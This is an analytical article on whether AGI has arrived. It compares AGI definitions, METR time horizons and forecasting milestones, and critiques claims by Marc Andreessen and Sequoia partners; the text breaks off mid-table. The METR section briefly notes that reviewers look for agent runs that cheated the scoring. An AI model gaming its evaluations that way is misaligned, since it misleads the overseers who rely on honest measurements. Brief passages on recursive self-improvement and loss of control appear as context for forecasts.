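# Is AGI here, near or far? Claims by Marc Andreessen and other industry voices, and how an AI company can weigh them

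## What AGI means and what a forecast of it says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The systems that might qualify are large models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text, code and images. These models can answer questions, write software or, with tools attached, carry out long series of steps as "agents". In 2026 some prominent investors and executives said that AGI had arrived, others expected it within a few years, and others thought it was distant. They disagree partly about facts, but they also use "AGI" to mean quite different things. People also tend to repeat a single date from a forecast without the range of probabilities it came from.

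### Four kinds of definition

The best-known definition of AGI is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that needs a person to check each step doesn't meet this definition, however capable it is, and neither does one that only matches the people it works with. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once considered using $100 billion in profit as the mark of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects that sort of test, because the iPhone also earned billions and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. OpenAI now uses the term less. The principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 deal more with the present than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

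A cognitive definition compares the system with the human mind and does not consider its economic effects. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses the term AGI only for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. This standard is hard to meet because a system fails if it lacks even one of them. A model that writes excellent proofs but cannot learn from its mistakes would not be AGI under this definition, even if it earned a lot of money.

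Hendrycks and his co-authors tried to make the cognitive idea of AGI measurable. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of cognitive skill. They took ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the score, graders adapt tests designed for people, and 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

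Those totals are now old, and they are less informative than the scores for individual abilities. GPT-5 got the full 10% for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7% for reasoning, 4% for working memory and 0% for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new experience and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that weighting the abilities equally is a choice, and they warn that a system could reach 90% overall and still have what amounts to amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that sorts AGI definitions into families, also points out that the scored definition leaves open whether a system must act on its own initiative or need only perform on request.

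A functional definition of AGI is based on what a user can get done with the system. The venture capital firm Sequoia uses the term in roughly this way.

A model might answer expert questions in law, chemistry and programming better than most specialists do, and finish many well-described jobs that take a few hours, but be unable to keep its work coherent through a week-long project without supervision.

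| Definition | What the system must do | Is the example model AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | No, if most valuable work needs more than a few hours of independence |
| Cognitive (Hassabis) | Show the full range of human cognitive abilities | No: it cannot build on its own experience over a week |
| Scored (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Reach 100% across ten abilities | No: with nothing for long-term memory storage it can reach 90% at most |
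| Functional (Sequoia) | Get done what the user wants done | Yes for a user whose jobs take hours, no for one who wants to hand over the week |

Real systems are not far from this example. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute where she works, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

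One plausible reason a week would be so much harder than an afternoon is the missing memory. Developers make up for it by giving the model a very long text containing everything so far, but Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that this workaround is expensive and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Even if everyone accepted that diagnosis and every test result, the user with short jobs could still call the model AGI and Hassabis could still refuse, and further testing would not resolve their disagreement.

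### Three kinds of claim

"AGI is here" is a claim about the present, so anyone with a definition and some evidence can check it today. It may well be true under the functional definition and false under the economic one.

Until 2030, readers can judge the forecast "AGI will come by 2030" only by its reasoning and by how the forecaster's earlier dates turned out. The date also depends on which event the forecaster means. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lists several that people have in mind when they talk about "timelines": a system with certain capabilities exists somewhere, AI has visible effects in the physical world, AI research runs with humans out of the loop, or human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could happen years apart. Diffusion, the spread of a capability into actual use across firms and institutions, adds a further delay, which the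 scored definition is not meant to predict.

Another kind of claim is conditional, that AGI will come by some date if nothing gets in the way. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dated its milestones "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", as quoted by Mowshowitz. That condition is easy to leave out when repeating the forecast, but it matters. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had publicly called for a voluntary slowdown, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump as opponents. If the companies do slow down and the milestone comes late, the forecast has not failed, because its condition did not hold. To get an unconditional date, a planner first has to estimate the probability of a slowdown.

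### Median, mode and the date in a story

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over many years rather than a single year. The median is the date by which she thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The mode is the most likely date, where the curve peaks.

For AI forecasts, the most likely year and the median year can be far apart. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of full coding automation by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. That puts 40 percentage points of probability in the five years before his median, about eight a year, and another 40 in the 52.5 years after it, less than one a year. If his distribution has a single peak, the peak very probably comes before 2032, and the long tail to the right makes the median later than the most likely year.

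A scenario describes one possible future, and its writers have to choose dates for it. They may choose the most likely year, or a plausible one that they think readers should consider. *AI 2027*, which Lifland's group published in April 2025, places its decisive events in 2027. The quantitative model behind it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, and Lifland's own median at the time was 2030 because he suspected the model had mistakes he hadn't found. These dates are compatible, but reporting 2027 as the group's prediction would misstate Lifland's view by about three years, and an uneventful 2027 would by itself be little evidence for or against his forecast.

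Wording can shift a median forecast even further. The same post cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics put AGI at 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition they were given.

### Time horizons

Much of the argument over AGI dates relies on one chart, in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On this page, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes its measurements of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure.

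METR starts with people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks as fast as they can, and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Then an agent attempts every task, usually six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring. Finally METR fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

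p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the task's length in human time, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the 50% horizon: put t = h and p comes out at one half.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, or h × (1/4)^(1/b). With b = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours has an 80% horizon of three hours. With b = 0.7, which gives a flatter curve, the 80% horizon is about an hour and forty minutes. (Both slopes are illustrations, not METR's estimates.) Because success declines gradually with task length, failures become rare only on much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is more relevant than the 50% horizon for a company that wants to hand work over unchecked, though one attempt in five still fails at that length.

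A twelve-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about twelve hours, not to how long the model works alone; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average success rate across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. When GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are based on newcomers to a project, such as freelance contractors, who need longer than people who know the code. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. METR states these limits itself, and Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* bases a broader critique on the gap between such tasks and real work.

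The growth has still been striking. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 at the end of 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The original paper found a doubling every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024.

The method becomes less reliable at the top of that list. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its twelve-hour estimate came with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This limit comes from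 the tasks, so it is not evidence that models stop improving at 16 hours or that they go far beyond it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, uses a broader set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but judgment lagged. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The 16-hour notice of May concerned the earlier tasks, so anyone who quotes a long horizon should say which set of tasks it comes from.

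Two outside re-analyses help show how far the chart can be trusted. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A model's horizon therefore rises from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines how errors in the human times would affect the results. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend looks more reliable than any single value on it, at least if the people METR timed on the hard tasks were no more skilled than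 those it timed on the easy ones, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines each AI system's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. No system has been tested on all of them, so a plain average would favor systems tested on the easier ones. Epoch instead fits a statistical model that gives each system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the system's expected result depends on the difference between the two. Because different systems have been tested on some of the same benchmarks, the model can put results from old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones on the same scale.

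The ECI scale has no natural zero, and its points do not correspond to hours or jobs. A higher ECI is good evidence that one model is stronger than another on this kind of test, but it doesn't measure how much more useful work the model does. In Hong's trial, the two models at the top of the index were among the six that fell short of an employee's standard. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI.

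### Milestones on the way

Some forecasters avoid the word AGI for most purposes and instead forecast when narrower milestones will be reached. The AI Futures Project uses a series of increasingly capable systems. The first is an automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It differs from the automated coder in what the forecasters call research taste, meaning skill at picking directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. After that comes top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and so could automate all white-collar work.

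The group uses AGI to mean TED-AI, which is far more capable than the well-educated adult in the scored definition. An automated coder, by contrast, could exist even if no product on the market met any of the stricter definitions of AGI. The reason to expect the steps to follow one another is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work.

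The forecasters date the first step by extending METR's trend to the horizon they think an automated coder would need, then adjusting for factors such as slower growth in computing power and help from AI itself. The required horizon is a guess. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, cut his estimate of it from three years to one year at 80% reliability because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time, and his median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter.

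The pace of the later steps is even less certain. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks) would arrive less than a year after the automated coder, and a 60% chance that it would arrive less than three years after.

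## Marc Andreessen's claim that AGI has already arrived

Marc Andreessen co-created the Mosaic web browser as a student, later founded Netscape, and in 2009 started the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. On 6 April 2026 he wrote on X that "AGI is already here." He did not define AGI, but he borrowed the novelist William Gibson's line that the future has already arrived but is unevenly distributed. The post passed 1.5 million views within hours, according to Analytics Drift's *Marc Andreessen Says AGI Is Already Here*, a critical piece on a small technology site.

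Six weeks later, in a three-hour episode of *The Joe Rogan Experience* released on 19 May, he described AGI as AI on a par with humans and said the industry had crossed that line about three months earlier. He credited GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.3. His personal test, quoted in TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago*, was that the AI's answer is better "99% of the time" than the one he would get from "basically almost any expert I have access to". He also said that ChatGPT had easily passed the Turing test when it launched in 2022 and that society never stopped to take this in.

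ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots* points out that Andreessen cited neither a scientific definition nor an industry consensus. That's fair, although no such consensus exists. His usage is closest to the functional definition. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had used the term about as loosely in November 2025, when he said that "we are already there".

### Better answers than the experts

The criterion has some merit. Nobody is a first-rate doctor, lawyer and programmer at once, so a system that matched specialists in all three fields would be broader than any person. Andreessen's comparison group is also unusually strong, because a billionaire investor can call experts whom most patients and clients will never meet. An AI that beats their advice probably beats the advice available to nearly everyone else.

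But for most of the questions behind the 99%, Andreessen is comparing a chatbot's actual answer with one he imagines an expert would give. He was talking about the answer he *would* get from an expert, and someone who has just had a satisfying answer from a chatbot seldom asks an expert as well.

Andreessen is also the only judge of the AI's answers. People consult experts on subjects they don't know well, so they can tell whether an answer is clear much better than they can tell whether it's right. Andreessen told Rogan that he has the AI explain a subject as if he were ten years old, then five, then two. Each version is easier to follow but leaves out detail that he or anyone else could have checked.

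Some of AI's advantage over doctors comes from time and patience. Andreessen used chatbots when he was ill and called them the best doctor in the history of the world because they were available around the clock and took him through things step by step. A human specialist would also do better with a whole night on the phone than with a ten-minute appointment. This availability helps the patient, but it is weak evidence about whether the doctor or the AI is more intelligent.

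A proper test would give the AI and experts the same questions and the same time, hide who wrote which answer, and have other experts grade the answers or wait to see how the patients fared. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York did part of this in a 2026 study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions. The researchers presented 60 clinician-written cases in 16 variations each and compared the 960 answers with doctors' judgment of how urgently the patient needed care. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care in 52% of the cases that the doctors considered emergencies. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes but badly on some where the danger was less obvious, including a diabetic crisis for which it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

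The study doesn't directly refute Andreessen, because the product was older than GPT-5.5, the cases were written rather than real, and no rival group of doctors answered under the same conditions. But it does show how an AI could earn a figure like 99% and still make serious mistakes. Suppose someone asks a thousand health questions, five of which concern emergencies. An AI that gave the better answer to every ordinary question but got all five emergencies wrong would score 99.5% on Andreessen's test and would be dangerous to rely on.

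Andreessen also offers as medical evidence that doctors everywhere now ask ChatGPT what is wrong with their patients. ForkLog pairs this claim with an American Medical Association figure that 81% of US doctors use AI in their work. That work includes paperwork, so the figure doesn't show how many use AI for diagnosis. The association wants such systems to remain an aid.

Even if the 99% figure were exactly right, better advice may not amount to general intelligence, because advice is only part of what an expert does. A doctor also examines the patient, orders tests, remembers what happened last year and notices when someone hasn't come back. A question-and-answer test can start from nothing every time, so it doesn't measure the ability to learn from experience. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage would not have counted against it by Andreessen's standard.

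Andreessen told Rogan that a developer at the cutting edge runs about 20 AI bots at once and checks their results every ten minutes, which leaves 30 seconds for each bot. Within a year, he expects developers to routinely have 10 to 20 assistants, each with 10 to 20 helpers, or 100 to 400 helpers in total. Eventually, he said, one person would oversee 1,000 agents and become "1,000 times more productive".

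With 1,000 agents, a person making the same ten-minute round would have 0.6 seconds for each. The forecast therefore depends on bots that can reliably check other bots' work, and a thousandfold gain also requires each agent to contribute as much as a developer working alone. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems, and an agent that a person had to check every ten minutes would not meet that description. The forecast about nested assistants can be checked in May 2027.

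### From coding to everything else

The X post contained no technical argument, but Andreessen had given one shortly before in an interview with the podcast Latent Space, *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw*, which a16z republished on 3 April. He concedes there that until the spring of 2025, well-informed skeptics could still dismiss language models as pattern completion that could write sonnets and rap lyrics but made things up too often for medicine or law. He then says four breakthroughs are actually working: language models themselves, reasoning (models such as OpenAI's o1 that work through a problem at length before they answer), agents, and self-improvement.

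He relies most on the example of coding. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, had said that AI now programmed better than he did, and nothing like that had ever happened before. Andreessen considers coding the hardest case in many ways, so he concludes that if AI works there, it will work in everything else.

Torvalds's remark was narrower than this. In January 2026 he wrote that an AI tool had done better than he could by hand on part of a hobby audio project, not on the Linux kernel. That part was a visualizer in Python, a language he doesn't claim to know well.

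Andreessen's own remarks point to a deeper problem with generalizing from coding to other fields. He told Rogan that AI was advancing especially fast in areas with "provably correct answers", including mathematics, physics and programming. A computer can run a program and test whether it works, so developers can train a model on enormous numbers of attempts without a person grading each one. If that explains the speed, coding is one of the easier fields for AI, and success there is weak evidence of success in teaching, management or negotiation, where nobody can check an answer quickly. The lag in judgment that METR reported in November fits this explanation.

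AI has still achieved remarkable results in fields where answers can be checked. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about unit distances, according to ForkLog. Andreessen's claim that AI now solves problems people could not is well supported, at least in mathematics. The evidence for it is much stronger than for the claim about expert advice, because other mathematicians can check the proof without having to trust the person who asked the question.

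### Which models, and when

Three months before the Rogan episode was about 19 February, two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3, both on 5 February. Andreessen was not alone in his reaction to these models. *AGI is Here*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, declared AGI after a little over two weeks with them. Its author was hesitant, acknowledged that the declaration might be early, and feared that people were nowhere near ready. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also brought his forecasts forward because of Opus 4.6.

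GPT-5.5 doesn't fit this chronology. OpenAI released it on 23 April, 17 days after Andreessen's post and 26 days before the episode, so it can't have contributed to AGI arriving in February. If AGI required GPT-5.5, his post of 6 April was false when he wrote it. He was probably just naming each company's current model, and the model he had in mind for February was probably GPT-5.3 or something close to it. But Gemini 3 dates from November 2025, so the models on his list came out over about five months.

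That is a wide window for an event he dates to "about three months ago". METR's time horizons were already growing fast before February, and setting a threshold on such a curve requires a criterion that one model fails and the next one meets. Andreessen's only number is the 99%, and he doesn't give the figure for December. The loose dating barely weakens the claim that AGI existed by May, but it suggests that he was reporting an impression that had formed gradually over some months, as it did for many heavy users.

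### The Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which. Andreessen said this test was the gold standard of AI for some sixty years, and that ChatGPT then "blew right through" it.

The best experimental evidence puts the event more than two years later. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran Turing's three-party version of the test. Each participant chatted with a human and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the human. When GPT-4.5 had been instructed to play a particular character, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Without that instruction, they picked it 36% of the time. In an earlier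 study by Jones and Bergen, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, did no better than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

Andreessen is right that a machine has passed a serious version of the Turing test and that life went on much as before, but he is wrong about which machine. The character instruction had a large effect on GPT-4.5's results, even though it changed the model's manner and not its knowledge. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were often judging manner, and five minutes of small talk can't show whether a system could do anyone's job.

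He uses the episode to argue that people underestimate AI because they keep overlooking milestones. This is a plausible explanation of why AGI might arrive to so little reaction, but it gives no independent reason to think that AGI has arrived, since we would also see little public reaction if it hadn't.

### Is generality enough?

Robin Sloan, a novelist who writes about technology, makes a better case for "AGI is here" than Andreessen does. His argument rests on the word "general". Earlier landmark systems each had one purpose: AlphaGo played Go, and AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins. Language models were also trained for a purpose, but they turned out to be able to do an open-ended range of other things. In *Winter Garden*, Sloan dates the arrival of AGI to 2020, when OpenAI's researchers showed that GPT-3 outperformed specially trained models on a wide range of language tasks.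 The programmer Simon Willison quoted the argument on his blog on 7 January (Willison, 2026), a month before the models that impressed Andreessen came out.

This argument doesn't depend on experts or the 99% figure. It defines generality by the kind of system rather than the level of skill, and under that definition it seems to me hard to reject.

but it also makes the claim old news. If AGI dates from 2020, nothing special happened in February 2026, and knowing that AGI is here says little about what the systems can now do.

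A commenter under *AGI is Here* proposed a stricter definition, under which an AI is narrow if it can't do some computer task that a typical person can. Average scores don't show whether a system meets this standard. Analytics Drift cites GPT-5.4's score of 75% on a test of everyday desktop tasks, against 72.4% for people, but a model can beat the human average and still fail tasks that most people find easy. One drawback of the strict definition is that a single odd failure would disqualify a system that did nearly everything better than its users.

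### Slow institutions

Andreessen claims that AGI is here but expects its effects to come slowly. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) says the "messy reality of 8 billion people" makes both utopians and doomers too optimistic about the pace of change. The summary in StationLM's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* lists the obstacles he sees as licensing rules, unions, civil service protections and government monopolies, which are strongest in healthcare, law, education and government. In June, he again said that the largest effects were still ahead and that many of the biggest barriers were institutional, in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a conversation with Navin Girishankar of the think tank CSIS.

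Sectors that keep AI out limit how much it can lower a household's costs, however capable it is. An AI may diagnose as well as a doctor, but if the law lets only a doctor prescribe, the patient still has to make an appointment and pay for it. Suppose half of a household's spending goes to sectors AI can enter freely and half to sectors that keep it out. Even if everything in the open half became free, the household's old basket of goods would still cost half as much as before.

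Both of Andreessen's theses can be true, since one concerns what AI can do and the other concerns what people let it do. Gibson's line about the future being unevenly distributed connects them. But the combination is hard to test, because Andreessen can blame institutions whenever AI has less effect than one would expect of AGI. A fair check is to look at places where institutions hardly get in the way. No licensing board stops Epoch AI from using a model as an employee, or OpenAI from leaving its research to agents. If the future is unevenly distributed, OpenAI should have most of it. Yet the models fell short at both organizations, so some of what holds AI back is still a lack of capability.

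Andreessen lists self-improvement among the breakthroughs that already work, apparently meaning agents that run and revise machine-learning experiments. But full recursive self-improvement would take place inside a few companies that don't need a union's consent to change how they do research, and slow adoption by hospitals and schools wouldn't delay it. People who fear a rapid loss of control mostly have recursive self-improvement in mind, so Andreessen's thesis is a much better reply to forecasts of sudden mass unemployment than to fears of losing control.

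In April, Andreessen called stories of job losses from AI "all fake" and promised a "massive jobs boom", according to a critical article in Common Dreams. The article contrasts this with a wave of layoffs that companies had attributed at least partly to AI, including 8,000 at Meta and about 17% of the workforce at Intuit. Those announcements don't prove that AI caused the layoffs, because blaming AI sounds better than blaming weak sales. Andreessen did tell Rogan about one downside for workers, the "AI vampire", who gets so much done with AI that he works more and sleeps less.

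Andreessen's optimism about jobs also limits what he can mean by AGI. *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026) describes AI as expanding human capability rather than replacing it, and a16z's summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026) calls it "cognitive augmentation". A tool that makes its user more capable is compatible with the functional definition. OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar, and if systems met it, employers would need a reason to keep hiring people. Andreessen's reason is that demand will grow with productivity. That may be right, but his experience with chatbots can't support a claim about economics.

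### What he said before

Andreessen's thesis about institutions predates his claim about AGI. In March 2023, in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, he argued that regulation already kept AI out of most of the economy, so AI would not put most people out of work even if it could. Three months later he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* ranks among his three seminal essays. It describes AI as a computer program that people own and control, with no wish to harm anyone. He expected AI to raise productivity and reduce drudgery, themes he discussed again with the investor Joe Lonsdale in Lonsdale's *Marc Andreessen and the Case for AI Optimism*.

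His view of the models has been less steady. Observer (2024) reported that, on a podcast released on 5 November 2024, he said GPT-3.5 had been far ahead of its rivals two years earlier, but six models were now on a par and "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Seventeen months later he said AGI had arrived. He now credits o1 with the reasoning breakthrough, but OpenAI had released a preview of it in September 2024, about eight weeks before he spoke of a ceiling. He missed its importance at the time, as did many others, and he deserves some credit for changing his mind in response to new evidence.

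Still, his record makes him a poor guide to how capable the models will be a year or two later. His advice also hardly changed. He favored building and investing in AI in 2023, when he thought of it as a promising tool, in 2024, when he saw a ceiling, and in 2026, when he saw AGI. So readers can't tell from his enthusiasm alone how capable he thinks the models are.

Analytics Drift cites an older example, Google Glass, a pair of computerized glasses. In 2013 Andreessen said that you put it on and knew it was the future, and he helped set up a fund for Glass startups. Google stopped selling it in 2015. One wrong prediction proves little about an investor whose business is to back many ideas that fail. But Glass existed and worked to some extent. Andreessen was wrong about whether people would want it, and his own thesis about slow adoption should make him wary of that kind of error.

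### What his firm stands to gain

a16z has a great deal of money in AI. Latent Space introduced Andreessen as fresh from raising $15 billion, and the podcaster Harry Stebbings, in a transcript on StationLM, put the total that the firm manages at over $90 billion. It has invested in OpenAI and xAI, two of the four companies whose models Andreessen named to Rogan, and in Cognition, which makes a coding agent. By his own account he has been on the board of Facebook, now Meta, since 2007.

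The belief that AI is already as good as an expert helps all of these companies sell, but it is less clear whether a belief in AGI does. Many of a16z's startups build products on top of other companies' models, and a model that could do anything a person can might make those products unnecessary. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook*, venture portfolios are designed to back several conflicting outcomes at once, so the firm doesn't need AGI to arrive in any particular year. Andreessen's own view, that the technology is ready to buy, the dangers are remote and regulation is the main obstacle, is probably the one that suits the firm best.

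The firm has spent heavily on politics with the same aim. It was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI. The fund started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. An early target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida residence. Sriram Krishnan left a16z to advise the White House on AI.

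None of this is unusual among people who talk about AGI in public. *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), an episode of an a16z show with OpenAI's chief futurist as the speaker, presented the idea that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it. Andreessen himself has asked who profits from a claim about AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he divided campaigners for AI regulation into sincere believers and "bootleggers", who included chief executives who would make more money if new rules kept startups out. The same reasoning applies to investors in those startups, who would make more money without the rules.

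## Sequoia, Air Street and other investors on AGI

In January 2026, almost three months before Andreessen's post, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, announced in *2026: This is AGI* that AGI was "here, now". They gave a definition, an example and a forecast, so there is more to check in their claim than in his. A month earlier, their colleague David Cahn had written that AGI would come in the 2030s at the earliest.

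### The ability to figure things out

Grady and Huang once asked leading researchers how they defined AGI. The researchers replied that they each had their own definition but would know AGI when they saw it. The two investors offer what they call a functional definition: AGI is "the ability to figure things out". They admit that this is too imprecise to settle any philosophical debate, and that they lack the "moral authority" to propose a technical definition.

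Grady and Huang say a person or machine needs knowledge, reasoning and iteration to figure things out. A model gets its knowledge from pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text, and this was enough for ChatGPT's success in 2022. Reasoning arrived in late 2024 with o1. Iteration means that an agent tries something, notices that it hasn't worked and tries something else. Grady and Huang thought Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding agents had become good enough at this only "in the last few weeks", so by their definition AGI arrived around the end of 2025.

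They credit two techniques for the improvement. AI companies use reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, to teach a model to stay on track for longer. Developers also build a "harness", software that surrounds the model and works around its known limits, for instance by passing notes from one stage of a job to the next. There is good evidence that harnesses matter. *State of AI Report 2026*, by the venture investor Nathan Benaich (2026), describes a controlled study in which researchers changed only the tools, context and feedback available to the model GLM-5.1. The model's success rate on 100 programming tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5%.

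In Grady and Huang's main example, a founder asks an agent to find a developer relations lead whom senior engineers will respect and who enjoys being on Twitter. The agent searches LinkedIn by job title and gets hundreds of profiles, but these don't show who is good at the job. So it searches YouTube, finds more than 50 conference speakers and keeps those whose talks drew a strong response. About a dozen also have a real following on Twitter. Three of the dozen have been posting less, which can mean they are losing interest in their jobs. One of the three has just changed jobs and another has just raised money for her own company, so the agent drafts an email to the third, having taken 31 minutes in total.

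Grady and Huang don't say whether this search really happened or whether the candidate replied. The story illustrates iteration well, because the agent drops an approach that isn't working without anyone telling it to. But the agent can only correct mistakes it can see. If the best candidate never speaks at conferences, the agent loses her at the second step, and nothing later in the search reveals the loss. If the agent narrows the field five times and each cut has a 90% chance of keeping the best person, she survives all five in only 59% of searches. The founder gets one plausible name either way and can't easily tell whether the search lost the best person. A programmer is better off, since a failed test often exposes the mistake.

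Grady and Huang concede that agents still "hallucinate, lose context", and sometimes head confidently in the wrong direction, but they consider these failures increasingly fixable. Their two different accounts of how long an agent can work are a larger problem. They argue that agents can now work on their own for hours, correcting mistakes as they go, as generally intelligent people can. At the end, they tell founders that the founders' agents can probably work reliably for about 30 minutes. Both statements could be true if agents sometimes manage hours but can be trusted for only half an hour. In that case, though, agents would still be less reliable than people, and employers care a great deal about reliability.

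They also borrow a test from another investor, Sarah Guo, which is whether you can hire the agent. They answer "soon" and list products that you can supposedly hire already, such as Harvey as a junior lawyer, XBOW as a security tester and Juicebox as a recruiter. They offer no results for any of them. Sequoia has invested in several of these companies, including Harvey and Juicebox, and the recruiting story describes the kind of work that Juicebox sells. Epoch AI's later trial is a more demanding version of the same test, and none of the six newer models in it met the institute's standard for an employee.

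The definition could be stricter without losing its appeal. It needs to specify which things an agent must "figure out" and how often it must succeed, because even a chess program has knowledge, reasons and tries alternatives. Adding learning would also help. A person who has recruited for one position usually recruits better for the next, but the three ingredients don't require an agent to remember its first search.

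In May, Grady and Huang repeated the claim with their partner Konstantine Buhler at Sequoia's AI Ascent conference. thehuman2ai's *Sequoia AI Ascent 2026* (2026) describes the agents discussed in that talk as able to work for hours or days.

### From half an hour to a century

Grady and Huang's forecast extends METR's trend in time horizons. They take a doubling time of about seven months and expect agents to be reliable at jobs that fill an expert's day by 2028, at year-long jobs by 2034 and at century-long ones by 2037. To check the dates, start with their own figure of 30 minutes in January 2026. The number of months needed is

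m = d × log₂(T / T₀)

where T₀ is the starting length, T is the length to be reached and d is the doubling time in months. A working day has 8 hours, a working year about 2,000 and a working century about 200,000.

| Task length | Doublings from 30 minutes | Sequoia Capital's date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
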